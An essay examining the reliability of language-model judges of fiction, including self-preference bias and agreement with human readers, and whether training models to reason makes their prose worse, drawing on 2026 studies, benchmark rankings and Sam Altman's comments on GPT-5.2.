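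*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 20 language models favoured their own answers when judging pairs that two other models had scored as practically equal. It measured how often each model picked its own answer regardless of which answer was shown first, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the model picked a given answer when neither was its own. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, was the most biased towards itself, picking its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most biased against itself, at 19.3% against 42.2%.

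This weakens the suspicion that Claude models lead EQ-Bench because a Claude model is the judge. Some suspicion remains because EQ-Bench has used different Claude models, and the test consisted of general requests such as how to clean a showerhead.

A judge's preference for models from its own family can also be small. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), large models judged smaller models' feedback on stories. Compared with the other judges, Google's Gemma favoured its own family by 3.8 points and Meta's Llama favoured its own by 2.6, while Alibaba's Qwen marked its own down by 2.8.

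A preference that many models share may matter more than a judge's preference for its own writing. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them. That would fit the perfect scores Llama gave to stories by five other companies' models. A shared preference would also be harder to correct, because replacing the judge with a rival's model wouldn't help if that model had the same preference.

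### The case for automated judges

Human judges cost much more than automated ones. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 to have two language models score 2,000 answers, and estimated that having three people score each answer would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. They assumed two or three minutes per answer, so the difference would be larger for stories that take ten minutes to read. A developer can therefore afford to test every new version of a model with an automated judge, but can hire a panel of novelists only occasionally.

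A weak judge can rank models correctly if it compares enough pairs of stories. Suppose readers prefer model A's story to model B's in 70% of pairs, and an automated judge agrees with them 60% of the time, whichever story they prefer. It will choose A in 54% of pairs (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4). Over 1,000 pairs, that margin is enough to show that A is better, although it makes A's lead look much smaller than it is.

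Judging more pairs of stories helps only if the judge's mistakes don't consistently favour one model. If one model fills its stories with metaphors and the judge scores metaphors highly, more pairs will make the wrong answer look more certain. Surge's hound story and Heilig's experiment with three plain sentences both suggest mistakes of this kind.

An automated judge can give consistent verdicts and still disagree with human readers. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) reports a small test with 30 pairs of texts, each reviewed by one person. The automated judge gave the same verdict on creative quality for 83.3% of pairs when the order of the texts changed, but agreed with the reviewer on only 40.0%. Chance agreement was below 50% because reviewers could declare a tie, and with 30 pairs the true rate could be anywhere from about 22%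 to 58%. On whether the texts had followed their instructions, the judge was slightly less consistent (76.7%) but agreed with the reviewers more often (63.3%). It is probably better suited to checking whether a story has the ten required elements than to judging its creative quality.

Judges trained on human choices have produced the most promising results, such as 78% agreement with human readers on LitBench and 81.8% on WritingPreferenceBench. Such a judge learns the taste of the people who made those choices, so a developer has to decide whose choices to train it on.

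### Whose taste is the standard?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with Reddit's voters 73% of the time. According to Surge, EQ-Bench's judge agreed with expert writers as little as 43% of the time when it too was based on Claude 3.7. Much the same judge can therefore look fairly reliable in one study and useless in another. The texts and instructions were different, so differences in taste between the voters and the expert writers can't explain the whole gap.

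Fein and colleagues trained a judge on Reddit votes and tested it on five public sets of writing comparisons, most of which consist of AI-written drafts and edits labeled by experts. It scored 66.8% on one set and between 47% and 54% on the other four. A good deal of what it had learned about Reddit's preferences didn't carry over.

An automated judge's agreement with human readers can depend on which readers are chosen. In the experiment with MFA-trained writers, experts usually rejected the prompted AI passages, while lay readers judging the same pairs slightly preferred them. A program that always picked the AI passage would therefore have agreed with the lay readers more often than chance and with the experts much less often. A judge that scores poorly against experts may have an ordinary reader's taste, and a company with a billion users may want a judge like that.

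No judge can agree with every reader when readers disagree. Suppose 70% of readers prefer one of two stories. Two readers picked at random will make the same choice 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and a judge that always picks the majority's favorite will match a random reader 70% of the time. An automated judge that agrees with individual readers 58% of the time may therefore be no worse than another reader. A score of 58% is less impressive on WritingPreferenceBench because the annotators had already agreed on a winner.

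The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 assessed the creativity of stories. Their verdicts had almost no correlation with those of experts, but the experts agreed only moderately with one another (kappa 0.41). People agreed more closely when they rated stories on a scale of psychological depth (0.72 on a similar measure). On that scale, language models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.51 with people's, rising to 0.68 for empathy. Automated judges may therefore be more useful for rating specific qualities that readers can agree on than for deciding which story is better.

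## Whether models trained for reasoning write worse

Human judges ranked GPT-5.2 well below its rivals for creative work, and EQ-Bench's judge scored it lower than OpenAI's older o3. Many users had come to believe that laboratories were making their models better at maths and code but worse at prose, and OpenAI had published some early evidence for this.

### From o1-preview to GPT-5.2

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. In a blind comparison reported in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), human trainers preferred o1-preview's responses to GPT-4o's by a large margin for data analysis, coding and maths, but not for some "natural language tasks". *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that the trainers preferred GPT-4o for "personal writing". Personal writing is probably closer to a letter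 than to a short story, and both models are now old, but OpenAI had no reason to exaggerate a weakness in a product it was launching.

At a town hall for developers on 26 January 2026, someone asked Sam Altman about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. "I think we just screwed that up," he replied, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said OpenAI had chosen to put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, which he still thought was right, and that with "limited bandwidth" it sometimes neglects one thing while it works on another. He said later versions of GPT-5 would "hopefully" write much better than GPT-4.5, but gave no date. He also said that even models meant for coding should write well.

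The complaint was that the prose was hard to read, which applies to emails and reports as much as to fiction. Altman was unusually frank about OpenAI's priorities, but he did not explain what happened to the model in training.

In *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*, Wilkins wondered whether progress in one skill would now come at the expense of others. That autumn, Jared Friedman argued that it already does in "LLMs That Write Well", an entry in *Requests for Startups*, the startup investor Y Combinator's list of ideas it would like to fund in winter 2027. He writes that current models sound more robotic than those of 2024 and 2025, and that the rewards that make models good at code "actively flatten voice and style". The entry cites no study, and Y Combinator has an interest in the problem being real and lasting because it wants to fund startups that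 would solve it.

### Three explanations

Friedman also says that the big laboratories will always choose coding over style if they have to choose. This explanation is separate from the idea that training rewards damage a model's writing. The model's reasoning could also make its writing worse.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before writing harms the text | A model writes better stories with its reasoning switched off, and worse ones the longer it reasons | One model with reasoning on and off |
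| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks changes the model's style | A model's stories get worse after this training, even with reasoning switched off | One model before and after reinforcement learning |
| The laboratory spent less effort on prose | A laboratory that works on prose can get good prose and good code from the same model | Two copies of a reasoning model, one with extra training in writing |

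Training for reasoning could plausibly make a model's fiction worse in two ways. A model that plans a story in detail might settle on a theme and then make every scene illustrate it. Reinforcement learning on code changes the same weights the model uses to write fiction, so habits that suit code could spread into its stories.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on the Olmo models, makes the best case that AI writing is weak for lack of effort, in Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*. Style competes with helpfulness, clarity and other goals in training, and it is harder to measure. Most users want to take in an answer quickly, and the people who produce training data are often paid per item, so they have little reason to spend longer on a richer one. Lambert also thinks there is no money in writing, and says that no company is willing to give up any ability in maths or coding for slightly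 better prose. His example is GPT-4.5, which wrote slightly better than other models but was slow and expensive, so OpenAI soon withdrew it.

Lack of effort explains a failure to improve better than it explains a decline. If OpenAI had only ignored writing, GPT-5.2 should have written about as well as the models before it. If it wrote worse than GPT-4.5, something else must have been responsible, perhaps reinforcement learning or the move to a cheaper model. GPT-4.5's unusually heavy training on raw text may also have helped its prose more than the absence of reasoning did.

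### Switching the reasoning off

Some models can answer with or without reasoning, which makes the first comparison in the table fairly easy. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Write*, tried it with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, changing only the instructions that switch reasoning on or off:

| Benchmark | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | 71.2 | 71.8 |
| HelloBench (writing) | 71.9 | 72.2 |
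| MATH500 | 86.8 | 96.4 |
| AIME 2025 (maths competition) | 20.9 | 67.3 |

Reasoning more than tripled the score on the maths competition but barely affected the writing scores. Language models scored the writing, and the writing tasks weren't only fiction, so these averages could miss a small effect on stories. But there is no sign that reasoning made the writing worse.

The researchers also had a Claude model classify the steps in several models' reasoning. On maths problems, the models often checked their answers and went back to try something else. On writing tasks, they mostly planned and seldom checked or reconsidered anything. This may be why reasoning helped so little, since novelists often spend more of their extra time revising than planning.

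In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) ran a similar test on the 7-billion-parameter "Think" version of Olmo 3. They suppressed its reasoning by putting an empty reasoning section in front of each answer. Its accuracy on geometry problems fell by 32%, but an automated judge's rating of its stories fell by only 4%. The stories also became slightly more varied. A measure of how much 16 stories written to the same prompt differ in meaning rose by 0.046, about 14% of what the model had lost in post-training.

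The researchers suggest that reasoning may impose a template on stories. If so, the template accounts for only a small part of their sameness. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) found that models' stories are more alike than people's, and that telling a model what to avoid or changing its temperature also did little to reduce the similarity.

The kind of reasoning may matter more than whether the model reasons at all. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) tested ten large models on filling in the missing parts of stories whose beginning and end were given. Asking the models to reason step by step led to only modest gains, with 64.0% of the completions averaging above 4 on a five-part rubric. Asking them to consider how things might have gone otherwise, known as counterfactual thinking, didn't help, and the share was 54.9%.

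### When reasoning spoiled the reviews

*When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (Liu, Bahja and Lee, May 2026) did find that training on reasoning caused harm, but in reviewing stories rather than writing them. Liu, Bahja and Lee trained three small models to review stories of 4,000 to 8,000 words. Each review gave a comment and a score from 1 to 10 on each of 14 criteria, such as pacing and originality. They trained one copy of each model on finished reviews alone, and another on the same reviews preceded by reasoning assembled from other models' comments on the story.

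The copies without reasoning gave scores closer to those in the training data. They also finished nearly all their reviews, while the copies with reasoning finished only 85.9% to 90.9%. In most of the failures, the model got stuck repeating the same point in its reasoning. Such loops were rare in the training data, so the models hadn't simply copied them.

The researchers judged the reviews by standards that don't suit fiction, since a story has no required parts or correct scores. A review counted as complete only if a program could find all 14 parts, and its scores counted as good if they matched those that other models had given. The study also trained models on examples of reasoning rather than with reinforcement learning, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI's training might have affected GPT-5.2. It does suggest that long reasoning can derail a small model, which would be a problem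 in any long piece of writing.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

Switching off a model's reasoning doesn't undo the training that taught it to reason. If that training had made the model's style worse, it would still write badly with its reasoning off, and the tests above wouldn't detect the damage. Testing for it requires copies of a model saved at different stages of training, which Olmo's developers release but commercial laboratories don't.

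In the New Yorker experiment, a larger Olmo model's fiction flattened mainly before reinforcement learning began. Li and colleagues measured its variety of style at 0.49 of the human level after preference training and 0.52 after reinforcement learning. The distance between the model's style and that of the human authors also barely changed, from 0.53 to 0.52. Rewards for code and maths were applied in this last stage, so they did not flatten this model's style.

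Karouzos and colleagues studied six models that went straight from raw text to reinforcement learning, which addresses the possibility that earlier training stages had already made the style so flat that little remained to lose. The models were rewarded for maths, code, following instructions or a general mix of tasks. This training seems to have barely changed their fiction. On story prompts, they kept almost all the variety of the base model, and an automated judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time.

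Sixteen stories from Olmo's base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories, compared with about 2.6 for both the "Think" and "Instruct" versions, although only Think writes out its reasoning. The same judge preferred both versions' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so their stories were less varied but much better, at least by a language model's standards. Instruct started from an early copy of Think, so it had some reasoning training too, but this comparison gives no sign that Think's stories were less varied than Instruct's.

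The same experiment slightly supports Friedman's claim about code. Averaged over all 15 tasks, models rewarded for code kept 88% of the base model's variety, while those rewarded for following instructions kept 99%. A test that code either passes or fails may leave less room for different solutions. But variety is different from voice, and most of the tasks have nothing to do with fiction.

An obvious weakness of these experiments is that they tested Olmo rather than GPT-5.2. The smaller Olmo's final stage of reinforcement learning used about 105,000 prompts, and OpenAI probably trains for far longer on far more prompts. With that much training, damage too small to see in Olmo might become noticeable. A base model also writes poor stories, so matching it half the time is a low standard.

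There is better evidence of harm from rewards that apply to the writing itself. *RLMR* (2025) trained a model on writing tasks and rewarded it only for meeting the constraints in the prompt. The model's score for following instructions rose from 74.78% to 83.94%, but its score for writing quality fell from 6.14 to 5.73, and its win rate on another writing test fell from 3.93% to 1.24%. One would expect this, because a reward for including a lighthouse and stopping at 500 words doesn't depend on how good the sentences are.

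That result is easy to confuse with Friedman's claim. In *RLMR* the model was writing, but the reward didn't measure how well it wrote. When a model trains on code, it isn't writing stories, so any effect on its stories is a side effect. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) says that training on verifiable rewards "ignores or hurts" qualities that a program can't check, such as clear explanation and consistent style. For fiction, the Olmo results mostly suggest that this training ignores such qualities rather than hurting them.

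### Seven readers and sixty pairs of stories

Apart from the o1-preview result, nearly all the evidence so far comes from automated judges and measurements of text. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used human judges. Reasoning models and older or plainer models wrote stories from the same 20 premises, most of them taken from r/WritingPrompts. Seven undergraduates in English and psychology, chosen from 70 applicants, read all 60 pairs of stories without knowing which model had written which. They chose the better story overall in each pair and compared the two on five qualities, such as empathy and engagement.

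| Reasoning model and its rival | Readers chose the reasoning model | Plausible range | Automated judge chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (usual reasoning) and GPT-4o | 60.0% | 43.4–77.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5 (more reasoning) and GPT-4o | 62.9% | 45.7–80.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 27.4–57.5% | 95% |

All three ranges include 50%, so the readers may have had no real preference in any comparison. The study could easily have missed a difference smaller than about 13 points.

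The readers chose GPT-5's stories over GPT-4o's for empathy nearly 70% of the time, despite GPT-5's reputation for colder writing. But the GPT-4o they read may not have been the version people missed, because OpenAI updated the model several times, and Arena's voters ranked the last version far above the first. GPT-5 and GPT-4o also differ in much more than reasoning, so even a clear win would not have shown that reasoning was the cause.

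Comparing the two settings of GPT-5 is a cleaner test because the model is the same. It used about 11,600 tokens of reasoning per story at the higher setting and 7,800 at the lower. If reasoning made stories worse, the higher setting should have received a smaller share of the votes. Its share was 2.9 points larger, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

DeepSeek's models are the better test of training for reasoning because R1 and V3 share a base model. Readers leaned against R1, most strongly on engagement, where they chose it 39.3% of the time, but they chose it 61.4% of the time for stirring emotion. R1's training changed the data, the goal and the style at once, so the researchers don't treat this as a clean test either. They know of no publicly documented frontier model that would allow one. Olmo comes much closer to a clean test, but it is a far weaker writer than the models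 people complain about.

The readers hardly agreed with one another. Two readers judging the same pair made the same overall choice 51.9% of the time, about the rate expected if readers split 60 to 40 on a typical pair (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52). One reader chose the reasoning model 80% of the time and another 36.7%, so a small group of readers could come out either way on whether reasoning models write worse.

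By contrast, the automated judge gave the reasoning model the higher score in 59 of the 60 pairs. It combined several language models and scored each story separately, and it had predicted human ratings of older stories reasonably well. A bias toward short sentences may partly explain the result, since GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. But it can't explain the judge's preference for R1 over V3, because their sentences were about the same length.

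If other language-model judges share this bias, a laboratory could train a model to reason and see its writing scores rise without noticing that readers liked the stories no better. The bias could explain part of o3's 288-point lead over GPT-4o on EQ-Bench. But EQ-Bench uses a different judge and has it compare stories directly, so the bias there may be smaller or absent.

### Reasoning models that write well

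Reasoning models do well when people vote on creative writing, which is evidence against the claim that training for reasoning ruins prose. A reasoning variant of Claude Opus 4.6 led Arena's creative-writing vote in June 2026. On 22 November, the top five models on Arena were all running at settings labelled High, xHigh or Max, which make a model reason for longer. GPT-4.5, which people remember for its good writing, was 71st.

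That counts against Friedman's claim that today's models write worse than those of 2024 and 2025, since Arena's voters evidently prefer many of the new ones. But the voters may not mind robotic prose, or may not read closely enough to notice it. The ranking also can't show how well the top-ranked models would have written without training in reasoning. Nearly every strong model now has such training, so there are no equally capable models without it to compare them with.

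Comparisons between versions of the same company's model give mixed results. On EQ-Bench, where an automated judge scores the writing, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 had a tiny lead of 13 points over the plain version. But Arena's voters ranked GPT-5 Chat above GPT-5 with high reasoning. These two may differ in their training for conversation as well as in how much they reason. Both ranked well below GPT-4.5, which suggests that reasoning before answering was not GPT-5's main problem.

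Researchers who tried to improve a reasoning model's prose have mostly succeeded by the measures they chose. *R2-Write* trained Qwen3-8B on examples in which the model criticises and revises its draft, then rewarded useful revisions. The model's WritingBench score rose from 71.84 to 83.80, compared with 78.42 for reinforcement learning without those examples. *RLMR* combined rewards for writing quality with rewards for meeting constraints, and did better on a larger model than a simple weighted sum of the two. People who assessed 200 samples were also satisfied more often with its results than with those of a model trained on writing quality alone.

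*Right in the Right Way* tried another approach, training a model on tasks with checkable answers while also rewarding it for text that matches what people write. The paper reports that this kept the gains in accuracy and substantially improved the qualities that a program can't check. This suggests that the trade-off depends on the reward and isn't inevitable.

But much of the evidence for these methods again comes from language models, and developers can optimize for the wrong thing. Lambert credits the makers of Kimi K2 with careful work on its creative writing, which many people praised. Surge AI's expert writers later ranked K2 Instruct 33rd out of 35.

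### GPT-5.2 and the promise about GPT-4.5

Competitors' models from about the same time are the best evidence that GPT-5.2 reflects one company's choice. Google and Anthropic also sold their models to programmers, so they faced the same pressures as OpenAI, yet both Surge AI's experts and Arena's voters preferred these two companies' models for creative work.

Altman's account fits this, since he said that OpenAI had neglected writing, not that reasoning had damaged it. His word shouldn't settle the matter, because neglect is the more comfortable explanation for a chief executive, who can promise to fix it in the next version. Both explanations may be partly right. Long training on code might make a model's style slightly worse each time, and some laboratories might do more than others to repair it. Outsiders couldn't tell a laboratory that made no repairs from one that had neglected prose.

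OpenAI seems to have improved on GPT-5.2's writing since Altman made his promise. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were both far above GPT-5.2 on EQ-Bench's April 2026 list. GPT-5.4 can still reason, so its position is evidence that a reasoning model doesn't have to write as badly as GPT-5.2.

But that list has no rating for GPT-4.5, the standard Altman set, and its judge is a language model. On Novelcrafter's test, GPT-5.4 was no better than the original GPT-5 at avoiding the stock habits of machine prose. Arena's top five in November included no OpenAI model, but that doesn't settle the question either, because a model could rank well below fifth and still be far ahead of GPT-4.5. The mixed reception of GPT-6 Astra's prose doesn't settle it either, because Altman was talking about GPT-5.

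GPT-5.5 probably writes better than GPT-5.2, which was the easier half of OpenAI's promise. To show that it kept the other half, OpenAI would need a blind test in which people compare stories by GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.5.
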